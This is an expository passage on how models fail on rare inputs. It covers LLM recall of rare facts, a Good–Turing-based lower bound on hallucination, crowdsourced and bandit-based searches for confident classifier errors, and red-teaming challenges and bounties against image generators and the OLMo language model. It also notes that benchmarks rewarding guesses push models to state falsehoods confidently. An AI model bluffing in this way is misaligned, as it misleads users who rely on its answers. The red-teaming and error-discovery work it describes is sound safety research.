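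A model can fail on a rare fact because it never stored the fact or because it cannot retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these causes using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. It calls a fact "encoded" if the model, given the original passage up to a name or date, usually supplies that name or date, and "known" if the model usually answers each of four questions about the fact correctly. Two of those questions reverse the fact, for example by naming a club and asking which band first played there.

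GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts. They still failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when they answered without step-by-step reasoning, and 11–12% when they reasoned first. The table shows Gemini-3-Pro's results, in per cent, by popularity, which the researchers measured by page views. The two recall rows cover only the facts that the model had encoded.

| | Most-viewed fifth of pages | Least-viewed fifth | Gap |
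|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5 | 94.5 | 5.0 |
| Recalled without reasoning | 84.6 | 63.3 | 21.3 |
| Recalled with reasoning | 95.9 | 83.4 | 12.5 |

This finding revises the earlier account, in which models fail on rare facts because they never memorised them. That account still fits small models. The 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma3 failed to encode 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version. But most of the larger commercial models' failures on this test were failures of recall. The finding may not extend to a fact that appears once on an obscure website. Developers probably prioritise Wikipedia when they choose training data, so even a Wikipedia page with few readers may be well represented.

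Surprisingly, reasoning helps even with questions that have no steps to work through, such as where a band first played. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two causes. The first is extra computation. When they replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one set of factual questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. The second is that the model brings up related facts as it reasons, which make the answer easier to retrieve. Giving the model a short list of those facts, with reasoning switched off, recovered most of the benefit.

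The related facts can be wrong, and answers that followed an invented fact were substantially more likely to be wrong too. Reasoning can therefore also cause errors, and the accompanying argument may make a wrong answer look well supported.

### Looking the fact up

Retrieval systems search for relevant documents and add them to the question. Kandpal and colleagues tested this approach on the GPT-Neo models. They first simulated a perfect search by supplying the Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer. Accuracy rose dramatically, most of all for rare facts, and the models now did better on rare facts than on common ones, as people had. With an ordinary search method that supplied three paragraphs, accuracy still improved for facts of every frequency. The search was slightly less likely to find the right paragraph for rare facts, so accuracy still depended somewhat on frequency.

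The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that failures on rare knowledge persist, although larger models have raised average performance. Smith and colleagues recommend retrieval for the rarest topics, but retrieval works only if someone has written the fact down where the system can find it.

### The Good–Turing estimate

The studies above count concepts that someone already thought to look for. A statistical method gives an idea of how much is missing altogether. Alan Turing devised it, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a sample has N observations, and n₁ items occur in it exactly once. Then the probability that the next observation is an item not yet in the sample, which statisticians call the missing mass, is about

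n₁/N.

If 50 concepts appear exactly once in 1,000 observations, the chance that the next observation shows a new concept is about 5%.

This is because an observation removed from the sample would be new to the other 999 only if its item occurred once. That is true of 50 of the 1,000 observations, or 5%, and the next observation should be new with about the same probability. If item i has probability pᵢ, the expected missing mass is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ over all items, and the expected value of n₁/N is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹. For large N the two are almost equal.

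The estimate assumes that all observations, including the next one, are drawn independently from the same source. A count made on electronics reviews would be a poor guide to how often book reviews contain something new. The estimate also gives only a total, so a missing mass of 5% could be one fairly common concept that the sample missed or thousands of very rare ones. It does not identify any of them.

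### A minimum error rate for facts seen once

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood produced by a language model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the Good–Turing estimate to calculate how often a model must hallucinate after pretraining. It extends an argument from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). The argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as people's birthdays, which follow no pattern.

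Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthdays appear there only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 20% of further statements from the same source would be about people whose birthdays are absent from the data. Pretraining makes a model imitate its source, so the model will state birthdays for such people about as often as the source does. It has no information about these birthdays, so a guess has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right. About 20% of the model's birthday statements should therefore be wrong.

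The theorem says that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the singleton rate, the share of examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays, and δ measures miscalibration. With s = 0.2 and δ = 0, the guaranteed minimum is 18.0% for 100 million examples and 7.7% for one million. For 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 0.90, which is larger than s, so the theorem gives no positive minimum.

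The singleton rate, s, is a share of mentions, not of people. If the data mentions 20 people's birthdays once and 80 people's birthdays ten times each, 20% of the people are singletons, but s is only 20/820, or 2.4%. The 20% in the birthday example is hypothetical.

The proof assumes that:

- each question has a single correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others;
- the training data contains no errors;
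- the questions put to the model come from the same distribution as those in training;
- there is only one way to write each answer.

Real data violates the last three assumptions, but Kalai and colleagues argue that this should normally make errors more common. The first assumption is more important, because if a pattern links the answers, a model can correctly answer questions it never saw. A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), likewise distinguishes one-off details, which lead to unavoidable errors, from recurring regularities such as grammar, which do not.

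These hallucinations need not be unknown unknowns. A calibrated model would have very low confidence in any one birthday, giving each a probability of about 1/365, but the user sees only a date. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. In this case, repeating the question exposed the model's uncertainty. Later training can also damage calibration. GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions less closely after reinforcement learning than before.

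### Why a model that abstains can avoid these errors

The bound applies to a model that imitates its training text, and δ measures how closely it does so. For the set of all answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/m, δ is the difference between how often the model produces an answer in the set and how often the training text contains one. Standard pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because when δ is large, rescaling the model's probabilities could improve its score.

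If the model outputs "I don't know" whenever a question was absent from its training data, its abstention rate exceeds that of the text by about s. δ is then about equal to s, and the minimum error rate falls to roughly zero. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme example of a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It never hallucinates, but its output would be a poor imitation of ordinary text.

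After pretraining, developers can train models to abstain when they are unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but not lower it. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 90%.

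Abstention has already greatly reduced errors on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini on 52%. Republic World (2025) reports that o4-mini got 75% wrong, while the newer model answered 22% correctly, which leaves 26% wrong. The newer model therefore made about a third as many errors, with slightly lower accuracy.

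### Objections to the singleton argument

Enough data might make the bound irrelevant. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one of Kalai and Vempala's original results stops giving a meaningful bound once the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. A second result avoids this by also assuming that all unseen statements have the same expected probability. How much a larger dataset weakens the bound therefore depends on whether real facts satisfy that assumption, and they may not.

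Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the role of calibration directly in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They varied the share of facts seen once in simulated data, and hallucination rose roughly linearly with that share. They then deliberately miscalibrated the model by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, which halved hallucination in some cases. Both findings fit the theory. The second also shows that a model can get around the bound without abstaining, although this method makes its probabilities less trustworthy.

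The argument also leaves out many errors, because it sets a minimum only for errors about facts the model could not have learned. Calderon and colleagues found that large models also often fail to recall facts they have stored. Retrieval can supply both kinds of fact, but Kalai and colleagues reply that tests that reward guessing still encourage models to guess when a search finds nothing.

The most substantial challenge is to the assumption that unseen facts follow no pattern. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) observes that Kalai and Vempala treat every unseen statement as equally likely to be true. Since false statements vastly outnumber true ones, a model would have almost no chance of stating a new truth. In science, however, existing knowledge makes some new statements much more plausible than others. If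 each plausible statement has an even chance of being true, a model that proposes them will average one discovery for every falsehood.

Uzunoglu and colleagues trained language models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and varied the singleton rate, the share of training facts that appeared only once. A higher rate led to more correct new proposals in both fields, so a high singleton rate can go with more discoveries as well as more hallucinations. The same distinction applies to rare concepts in image data. A model could label a white dog correctly without having seen one before, because white dogs have enough in common with black dogs, whereas it could not infer a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays.

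## Paying people to find examples the model gets wrong

Counting the concepts in a training set covers only those that somebody thought to count. People can often think of others, and since about 2011 researchers have paid them to come up with examples that classifiers get wrong. The best-known attempt is Beat the Machine, which Attenberg and colleagues built to test two classifiers meant for online advertising, one for hate speech and one for adult content.

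Beat the Machine paid workers for pages that the classifier got wrong. An earlier scheme, which worked less well, paid workers to search the web for pages of a given kind (Ipeirotis, 2011, *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*). This was a quick way to collect training examples of rare content, but the workers had no reason to look for anything new, and after a while they sent in pages much like those they had already submitted. The classifier did very well in tests because the test pages came from the same pool, but it then failed with high confidence on other kinds of pages.

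### How Beat the Machine works

In the first version, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk submitted the addresses of web pages that they expected the classifier to mislabel. They earned 1 cent for every five pages, plus up to 50 cents for each page that the classifier did mislabel, so their pay depended almost entirely on finding errors. Trusted judges, recruited separately to make cheating harder, decided the correct labels.

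This version was too slow. The judges took anywhere from a few minutes to a few hours, and meanwhile the workers couldn't tell whether their ideas were any good. So Attenberg and colleagues had the classifier label each page immediately and show the worker its answer. A worker who thought the answer was wrong could then submit the page for provisional points, which turned into cash once a judge agreed.

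The faster version gave workers bad incentives. The researchers wanted hate speech that the classifier passed as benign, but harmless pages are far more common than hate speech, so workers found it much easier to look for harmless pages that the classifier flagged by mistake. Some workers also cheated by submitting random pages and claiming every time that the classifier was wrong.

The researchers dealt with both problems by splitting the work into two tasks, one for objectionable pages that the classifier missed and one for benign pages that it flagged. Workers then knew which error to look for, and the system could reject many useless submissions without a judge. For example, if the task was to find missed hate speech, the system could reject a page that the classifier clearly labelled as hate speech.

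The last change made the bonus grow with the classifier's confidence in its mistake. An error at nearly 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents, and one at 75% confidence earned proportionally less. Workers also got a small bonus for a page the classifier labelled correctly but with only 60% confidence. Under the earlier flat bonus, a borderline page earned as much as a serious miss, so workers had no particular reason to look for unknown unknowns.

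All of this depends on the judges being right, and cheap labels can be very bad. In an example from Ipeirotis, 85% of websites are suitable for everyone and 15% are pornographic. A spammer who labels every site "suitable" without looking is wrong 15% of the time. An honest worker who gets 80% of each kind right is wrong 20% of the time, so a firm that ranked its workers by error rate would prefer the spammer. Ipeirotis instead scores workers by how much their answers narrow down the true label. Someone who always gives the same answer provides no information and scores zero.

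### What the workers found

Attenberg and colleagues compared Beat the Machine with the usual quality check, in which people inspect equal numbers of pages from each confidence band. Student interns did the inspecting. The table shows the share of pages that the model had misclassified.

| Classifier | Pages sampled by confidence band | Pages submitted to Beat the Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | over 25% |
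| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

The difference in error rates is less informative than it looks, because the researchers could have raised the rates in the first column by taking more pages from the low-confidence bands. Almost all of the extra errors would have been known unknowns.

The severity of the errors is better evidence. In a quarter of the errors workers found, the classifier had labeled an objectionable page benign with 100% confidence, whereas most errors in the banded sample were near the decision boundary. If that fraction holds for both classifiers, about one submission in 15 was an error made with 100% confidence.

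They did not report what each error cost, but other figures from Ipeirotis allow a rough estimate for adult content. A student intern could classify 200 websites an hour for $15, or 7.5 cents per site. At an error rate of 16%, each error in the banded sample would have cost about 47 cents. An error from Beat the Machine would have cost up to 81 cents: a bonus of up to 50 cents, 30 cents for judging four submissions, and about 1 cent of basic pay. Beat the Machine may therefore have cost more per error overall, but it could still have cost less per confident error, since so few of the errors in the banded sample were confident.

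The cost of finding a new blind spot is harder to estimate. Ipeirotis reports that once workers found a blind spot in the classifier, they kept going back to it, and gives multilingual pornography as an example. A hundred such pages would count as a hundred errors, although the developers might learn little from the last ninety-nine. Attenberg and colleagues did not group the errors, so the number of separate blind spots workers found is unknown.

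The results also don't show how common these errors are in ordinary use, because the 27% is a share of pages that people chose expecting the classifier to fail. Hardly anyone may visit some of those kinds of pages. Ipeirotis planned to search the web for pages similar to each new error, estimate how many there were, and pay more for common kinds of error.

### Whether the errors were related

The errors the workers found had patterns, which made them more useful to developers than unrelated oddities would have been. Attenberg and colleagues trained a model on the workers' pages alone, and it distinguished missed objectionable pages from false alarms fairly accurately. A model trained and tested in the same way on the students' pages was less accurate, as one would expect if those pages were mostly ambiguous cases.

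Each model did badly on the other group's pages. The researchers concluded that the two methods find different errors and that both are worth using. But this result isn't evidence that the workers found most of the classifier's confident errors, because a collection of pages mostly from two or three blind spots could produce it too.

Since the errors followed patterns, a second model could predict some of the classifier's confident errors, turning those unknown unknowns into known ones. Ipeirotis proposed using these predictions to discourage repetition, by paying the most for confident errors that nobody could yet predict, less for those that were already predictable, and very little for pages on which the classifier was unsure. *So You've Built a Machine Learning Model… Now What?* (Provost, 2017) attributes a simpler scheme to the 2015 journal version of *Beat the Machine*, which pays $1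 for beating the machine and a tenth of a cent if the machine "already knows".

Experts can also do the searching. In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, Ipeirotis described building a system to detect misconduct in financial institutions. The data already included past cases, so he asked financial analysts to invent kinds of misconduct that nobody had caught yet. Most crowd workers would not know enough about finance to do this.

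### Searching a fixed collection of photographs

A worker can find a web page about almost anything with a short web search, but Han and colleagues argue that asking people to find a model's errors works much less well for images. They consider it unrealistic to ask people to create pictures that a classifier will get wrong. They think searching the web for such pictures is possible, but too difficult to do on a large scale.

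Google's CATS4ML challenge ("Crowdsourcing Adverse Test Sets for Machine Learning"), which took entries until April 2021, avoided this difficulty by having people search existing photographs. The photographs came from Open Images, a public collection of about 9 million. Software had assigned most of the labels, and people had checked only a small portion of them. Participants looked for photographs they thought the software had labelled wrongly, and scored points when human raters disagreed with the average score from several models. Google wanted ordinary photographs that people could interpret reliably, not images altered to fool a machine.

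*Is a picture of a bird a bird?* (Parrish, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 23 labels, including "bird", "muffin", "nurse" and "funeral". Ten people submitted over 14,000 image-label pairs, of which 10,668 were valid and unique. This shows that a small group can produce thousands of candidate errors if it has a large collection of images to search. But the method cannot find concepts that the collection lacks, and the choice of labels limited this search further.

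The researchers had many people rate each pair and counted an answer as clear if at least 66% of the ratings agreed. By this standard, 4,300 photographs showed what the label described, 2,264 did not, and 4,104 (38.5%) were ambiguous. Raters rejected the label "chopsticks" for 702 of 810 clear photographs, so participants seem to have mainly found things the software had mistaken for chopsticks. Raters accepted "bird" for 1,305 of 1,348 clear photographs, which suggests that participants mostly found birds the software had missed.

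Parrish and colleagues then ran six image classifiers on the 6,564 clear pairs. At least one classifier was wrong on 72.8% of them, and all six were wrong on 710 pairs, or 10.8%. All six were versions of InceptionV2 that Google had developed between 2015 and 2022, so a different kind of model, even at the time, might not have misclassified the same images. The analysis recorded only whether each classifier was right, not how confident it was, so the number of unknown unknowns among these errors is unclear.

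Raters also picked out likely reasons for the errors, sometimes more than one per pair. Of the 710 pairs that every classifier got wrong, 55% involved something that looked like what the label named, such as a bat labelled "bird". In 33% the object had an unusual appearance, and in 30% the background was misleading. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* (Paritosh, 2021) describes how the organisers turned the submissions into a "black-swan" test set, named after the term for a rare event that nobody expects.

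The ambiguous photographs are a problem for any search of this kind, because a prediction can only be wrong if there is a right answer. For over a third of the submissions, people could not agree on one. They may disagree, for example, about whether a painting of a bird, a team mascot or a roast chicken counts as a bird. For one picture, most American raters accepted the label "bird", most Canadian raters rejected it, and every Indian rater was unsure.

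The wording of the question also affected the results. Some raters had to say whether the label applied to the image, and others whether a machine's answer about it was correct. Among the 8,325 image-label pairs that received both questions, the result changed for 35.8%. Nearly all of these changes were between a clear answer and an ambiguous one, and only 15 pairs switched between a clear yes and a clear no. Attenberg and colleagues had assumed that nobody would dispute the true label. That assumption may be reasonable for the most blatant hate speech, but people who look for difficult cases will tend to find disputed ones too.

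### Having people describe the errors

In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) asked people to write a sentence about each of a model's errors, to find out what the errors had in common, which a list alone doesn't show. The researchers trained a network to detect whether a person in a photograph is wearing glasses, which it did with over 99% accuracy. They then showed Mechanical Turk workers photographs it had got wrong and asked for the likely reason. Each worker described three errors for $1, or about $12 an hour, so the 163 reports in this experiment cost roughly $55.

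These workers did not discover any errors, because the researchers already had the true labels and chose the photographs. In a deployed product, users would have to notice the errors. Cabrera and colleagues imagine a photo booth at passport control where travellers can report that the system has failed to recognise their glasses. Such reports would not work for hate-speech filtering, because the people affected by a hateful page usually don't know a filter has let it through.

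The researchers built a program called Deblinder to make sense of hundreds of reports. It extracts key phrases and arranges them on a map by meaning, so that "frames" appears near "rims" and "hat" near "helmet". A developer can look for clusters, read the reports behind them and propose a pattern. Of the ten people with machine learning experience who tried it, seven proposed that the network had trouble with thin, clear or rimless glasses, five suggested dark or tinted lenses, and four suggested covered eyes. This agreement is encouraging, but they were all reading the same reports.

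The reports describe only failures, so they cannot establish a pattern by themselves. Even if twenty of them mention clear frames, the network may be right about most people with clear frames. A worker can also be wrong about the cause. Perhaps the network failed because those people all wore their glasses low on the nose. Deblinder therefore lets developers find new photographs that fit the pattern and see how often the network is right. Developers can also edit a photograph, for example by darkening the frames, and check whether the answer changes.

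Image search made the first test fairly easy, which partly answers the objection from Han and colleagues. Cabrera and colleagues used phrases such as "person with covered face" to collect 750 photographs from the web, and kept the 673 that matched the description. Training on these improved the network more than training on a similar number of other new photographs. Finding images is therefore practical once somebody can say what to look for. The objection still applies to the earlier stage, when nobody knows what is difficult for the classifier, and to images such as X-rays that are hard to find through a public search engine.

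Workers also need to understand the input to report failures. The developers in the study thought the method would suit pedestrian detection and image captions but not financial data, where most people could not recognise a mistake. Some captioning errors follow a pattern that is obvious to a person. In a second experiment with 55 reports, many workers mentioned frisbees, because the captioning model often described a standing dog as holding one whether or not the picture contained a frisbee.

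### Predicting gaps before collecting the data

All of these methods need a trained model. Hu and Strout (2018), in *Exploring Stereotypes and Biased Data with the Crowd*, asked whether a crowd could predict problems before a research team collected its dataset. If workers could list the stereotypes that photographs of everyday activities were likely to contain, the team could include other kinds of picture. Each worker received 5 cents for suggesting three stereotypes.

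The first questionnaire, with 174 workers, drew many single-word answers such as "lazy" or "emotional", and 16% of the answers had fewer than three words. Hu and Strout realised they had never told the workers to describe a scene a camera could capture. They rewrote the instructions, added more examples and sent the questionnaire to new workers, 148 of whom replied. The share of very short answers fell to 5.4%, but many of the longer ones were still of no use. Some workers repeated the examples from the instructions, although Hu and Strout had asked for new ideas, and one suggested "Waiting in line for coffee".

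Some of the suggestions were good. One worker described a left-handed person being scolded for using machinery incorrectly. Several mentioned stereotypes about hair, and others raised sexuality or disability. Another pointed out that films use huskies to play wolves, which Hu and Strout thought useless until they realised it might help with a dataset of dog breeds. They credited the crowd with "modest abilities" and did not recommend their exact method to other researchers, who would have to read many useless answers to find the few good ones.

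Low pay may have been part of the problem. Workers spent an average of 377 seconds on the second questionnaire, so they earned about 48 cents an hour, a twenty-fifth of what Cabrera and colleagues paid. They also never learned whether their suggestions were any good, whereas a player of Beat the Machine sees within moments whether an idea has worked and can try another. Hu and Strout could not have told them, because there was no dataset to check the suggestions against. The study therefore shows how varied and specific the suggestions were, but not whether they were correct.

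A crowd can have gaps too. About three-quarters of the workers lived in the United States, and nearly as many described themselves as white. They offered few stereotypes about white people in the first questionnaire, probably, Hu and Strout thought, because of who had answered. Workers from other countries widened the range. One suggested the idea that women should not go out after eight in the evening, which an American research team might not have thought to include.

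### Searching for rare failures in generative models

More recent projects pay or invite people to test models that generate text and images. Testers mostly do not have to search for new pictures, because they can create a new case by typing a sentence. Unknown unknowns are harder to define for these models, because an image generator does not normally give a confidence score for its picture and many requests have no single correct response. The projects therefore look for failures that developers have overlooked, whatever the model's confidence.

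The organisers of CATS4ML later worked on Adversarial Nibbler, a challenge in which people look for harmless-seeming requests that lead an image generator to produce harmful pictures. *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* (Aroyo and Smith-Loud, 2024) describes a second round, held with communities in Sub-Saharan Africa to find rare safety problems that standard tests may miss. Testers from different places can be expected to try different things, an advantage that Hu and Strout's mostly American crowd lacked.

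Cash rewards have also returned, with a different test of success. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-ended bounty in August 2024, in which 495 hackers tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Participants had to show that the public needed to know more about the model's purpose, capabilities or hazards. A panel that included members of OLMo's safety programme decided which reports justified a change to the model's documentation, and paid for those. Repeated reports are less of a problem under this rule, because a flaw needs documenting only once. But the rule depends on the judgement of a panel from the organisation under test, whereas the judges in Beat the Machine only had to say whether a page contained hate speech.

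*WeAudit* (2025) relies on discussion instead of competition. Its users explore the output of image generators, compare and check one another's findings, and write reports for developers. The design drew on interviews with 11 users and seven people who worked on AI in industry. In a trial lasting several weeks, users found subtle problems that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, and industry practitioners said they could act on the reports.

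*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) builds on this system and identifies two limits of relying on people. No fixed group of testers can cover everything that users might ask a generative model. Inventing harmful requests also burdens testers more than reviewing existing harmful material does. The paper proposes dividing the work between people and AI. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), crowd workers have the narrower job of deciding which cases of bias in AI agents' decisions deserve priority, and explaining why.

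Software can now invent some of these examples. *ProEval* (2026) uses one language model to write questions that another is likely to get wrong, and adjusts its search based on the results. On one reasoning task, GPT-5 failed on 18.9% of these questions, compared with 5.1% of questions generated at random. However, the questions imitated two existing tests, one of implicit reasoning and one of mathematics, so *ProEval* searched a much narrower range of possible failures than the hackers who tested OLMo.

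## Algorithms that choose which confident predictions to check

Crowd workers and language models can create inputs that a classifier gets wrong. But an organisation often has plenty of real inputs and lacks only the true labels, so it has to decide which of the classifier's confident predictions people should check first. Lakkaraju and colleagues published the first algorithm for making this choice. Later algorithms differ mainly in their criteria for a good set of errors.

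### The search problem

The search starts with a pool of inputs that the classifier has assigned to the critical class with a confidence above the threshold. An oracle provides the true labels of up to B inputs from the pool. The algorithm picks an input, receives its label and uses that label to pick the next one. It has the features of every input and the classifier's confidence, but no access to the training data or the classifier's internals.

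Many users of classifiers can see neither the model nor its training data. Lakkaraju and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a risk assessment tool for criminal sentencing. Bansal and Weld had in mind the ready-made classifiers that companies such as Microsoft and Amazon offer as web services. A customer's data probably differs from the company's training data, so the classifier may be less accurate than advertised.

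Lakkaraju and colleagues give each check a utility:

u(x) = e(x) − γ · cost(x).

Here e(x) is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right, cost(x) is the cost of the label on a scale from 0 to 1, and γ sets how much the cost matters. The experiments used γ = 0.2. Every photograph had a cost of 1, so checking a wrong prediction had a utility of 0.8 and checking a correct one had a utility of −0.2. For text, the cost rose with length, from 0 for the shortest item in the dataset to 1 for the longest. The aim is to maximize the total utility of the B checks.

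### Sorting the pool into groups

The first stage of their algorithm, descriptive space partitioning, divides the pool into groups with similar features and confidence. Errors should cluster within these groups, as they did among the white dogs.

Each group has a description, which is a short list of conditions that its members meet. For reviews, a description might be "contains 'plot' and does not contain 'battery'". For photographs, the conditions concern which small patches of similar pixels are present. A standard data-mining algorithm supplies a large set of candidate descriptions, and each candidate q gets a weight:

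g(q) = λ₁g₁(q) − λ₂g₂(q) + λ₃g₃(q) − λ₄g₄(q) + λ₅g₅(q).

The terms have these meanings:

- g₁ is the total distance between the members' features and the group's average, and g₃ is the same for confidence. Both are small for a compact group.
- g₂ and g₄ are the distances from the members to the averages of the other candidate groups, again for features and confidence. The formula subtracts them because a good group stands apart from the rest.
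- g₅ is the number of conditions, which favours short descriptions.

The λs set the importance of each term. The algorithm then looks for the set of descriptions with the lowest total weight that covers every input in the pool. This is the weighted set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best answer. Lakkaraju and colleagues instead use a greedy method, which repeatedly adds the description that covers the most uncovered inputs per unit of weight. For example, it picks a description that covers 30 new inputs at a weight of 10 over one that covers 40 at a weight of 20. An input that fits several of the chosen descriptions goes to the group whose average is nearest to it.

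The greedy solution's total weight is at most about ln N times the minimum possible, where N is the pool size. This guarantee is loose, since ln N is 7.6 for a pool of 2,000. The usual proof also requires positive weights, and the two subtracted terms could make a weight negative.

For the groups to be useful in practice, the errors should be concentrated in a few of them. The entropy of the errors was 32–37% lower than in random groups. It was also lower than in groups made by k-means, whether k-means used the features, the confidence scores or both.

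### Choosing which group to sample

The groups do not show where the errors are, so the second stage searches for them by sampling. It treats the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler must divide plays between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that are still largely untested. Here each group is a machine, each check is a play, and the utility is the payout.

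The algorithm, called Bandit for Unknown Unknowns, first checks one random input from every group. After that, it always samples from the group i with the highest value of

ū(i) + √(2 ln N / N(i)).

In this formula, ū(i) is a weighted average of the utilities from earlier checks in group i, N(i) is the sum of their weights, and N is now the sum of the weights over all groups. The square root is an uncertainty bonus, which is larger for groups with few checks. Suppose group A has an average utility of 0.5 and a total weight of 8, and group B has an average of 0.3 and a total weight of 2. The bonuses are 0.76 and 1.52, so A scores 1.26 and B scores 1.82. The algorithm samples from B next, even though A has the higher average utility.

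A slot machine's odds stay the same, but every check removes an input from its group, which changes the share of errors among those left. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore discount older results. At step t, the result of a check made at step j in group i has the weight

ϑ = (nᵢ − mᵢ(t)) / (nᵢ − mᵢ(j)),

where nᵢ is the original size of the group and mᵢ(t) is the number of its inputs checked by step t. The weight is the number of inputs left now divided by the number left then. (Their text describes the ratio the other way round, but only the formula gives weights of 1 or less, as a discount should.) If 40 inputs were left at the time of a check and 20 are left now, its result counts half. If nobody has sampled the group since, the result keeps its full weight, however long ago it was.

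The theoretical case for this discount is weaker than it looks, because the algorithm draws inputs from a group at random and the order of the results therefore gives no information about the errors that remain. If it has found three errors, the same number remain whether those three came in the first ten draws or the last ten. An estimate based on the number of errors found and the number of inputs left could therefore give every result the same weight.

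The bandit's choices on the cat-and-dog photographs were nevertheless sensible. It sampled often from the group of white chihuahuas until none were left, and often from the brown dogs. It sampled less from the white cats, which the classifier usually labelled correctly.

### The first experiments

Lakkaraju and colleagues used four datasets, a confidence threshold of 0.65 and a budget of 20% of the pool.

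| Dataset | Critical class | Source of the confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 sentences from film reviews | Positive | Subgroups of negative sentences removed from training |
| 10,000 sentences about films | Objective | Subgroups removed in the same way |
| 50,000 Amazon reviews | Positive | Trained on electronics, tested on books |
| 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs | Cat | Only black dogs and non-black cats in training |

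They measured regret, which is how far a method's total utility falls short of that of an ideal method that always samples from the group with the highest expected utility. When all the bandit algorithms used the same groups, theirs had the lowest regret on three of the four datasets, averaged over 100 runs. On the Amazon reviews, a standard algorithm called discounted UCB did slightly better. At each step, it multiplies the weight of every past result by a fixed factor, in this case 0.5, even if it has not sampled that group since. Its performance depended on this factor, which a user would have to guess in advance, whereas their algorithm has no such setting.

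The complete procedure, using its own groups, also beat random selection and a search that checked the least confident predictions first. It also beat two methods that looked for inputs unlike the training data, even though those methods had access to that data. One likely reason is that a white dog is not very different from the black dogs and white cats the classifier was trained on.

A budget of 20% is large. An organisation with 100,000 confident predictions would have to pay for 20,000 labels, so these experiments give little evidence of how the bandit performs when labels are scarce.

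### Rewarding coverage instead of a count

Bansal and Weld objected that this utility gives as much value to another copy of a known error as to the first example of a new kind. The bandit adds to the problem because, once it finds a group full of errors, it is rewarded for continuing to sample from that group. They illustrated this with an idealised bandit that always draws from the group with the highest concentration of errors. Most of the first five errors it found in the cat-and-dog photographs were tabby cats near what looked like a cage.

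They also objected that a simple count doesn't measure how well the errors show the extent of a blind spot, and that it gives an error on a very unusual input as much weight as an error on a common input, which many users could run into.

Their alternative treats each error as explaining the inputs around it. If Q is the set of inputs checked so far and S is the set of errors among them, the utility is

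U(Q) = Σₓ c(x) · max sim(x, q), with the maximum taken over all q in S.

The sum runs over the whole pool, including inputs that nobody has checked. The similarity sim(x, q) is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. Each input therefore contributes its similarity to the most similar error found so far, weighted by the classifier's confidence in its prediction for that input. If the search has found no errors, the utility is 0.

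Suppose the pool consists of two pairs of inputs. All four predictions are wrong and have a confidence of 0.9, and the similarity is 0.8 within a pair and 0 between pairs. If the search finds both errors in the first pair, each explains itself fully and neither explains the second pair:

0.9 × (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 1.8.

If it finds one error in each pair, the total is

0.9 × (1 + 0.8 + 1 + 0.8) = 3.24.

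In both cases, a plain count gives 2 and the first error found is worth 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62. A second error from the same pair adds only 0.18, because the first already accounts for most of it, while one from the other pair adds another 1.62.

This is a case of diminishing returns, which mathematicians call submodularity. If Q₂ is part of a larger set Q₁, checking a further input adds at least as much to the score of Q₂ as to that of Q₁. Finding the best possible set of checks is intractable even for someone who knows where all the errors are. But because of submodularity, such a person would reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score by always choosing the most valuable remaining error.

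A real search does not know where the errors are, so Bansal and Weld's algorithm estimates the probability φ(x) that each prediction is wrong. It then checks the input for which φ(x) multiplied by the gain in coverage is largest. The best version took its initial estimate, φ₀(x), from the classifier's confidence. After each check, it updates the estimate for every input in the same cluster:

φ(x) = (λφ₀(x) + errors found in the cluster) / (λ + checks made in the cluster).

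The setting λ determines how quickly the results of checks override the initial estimate. With λ = 5 and an initial estimate of 0.1, three errors in four checks raise the estimate to (0.5 + 3)/9, or 0.39. Other inputs in the cluster now look more likely to be errors, but those close to the three known errors would add little coverage. The search therefore favours inputs further away in the same cluster, or in a different one.

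### Who wins depends on the measure

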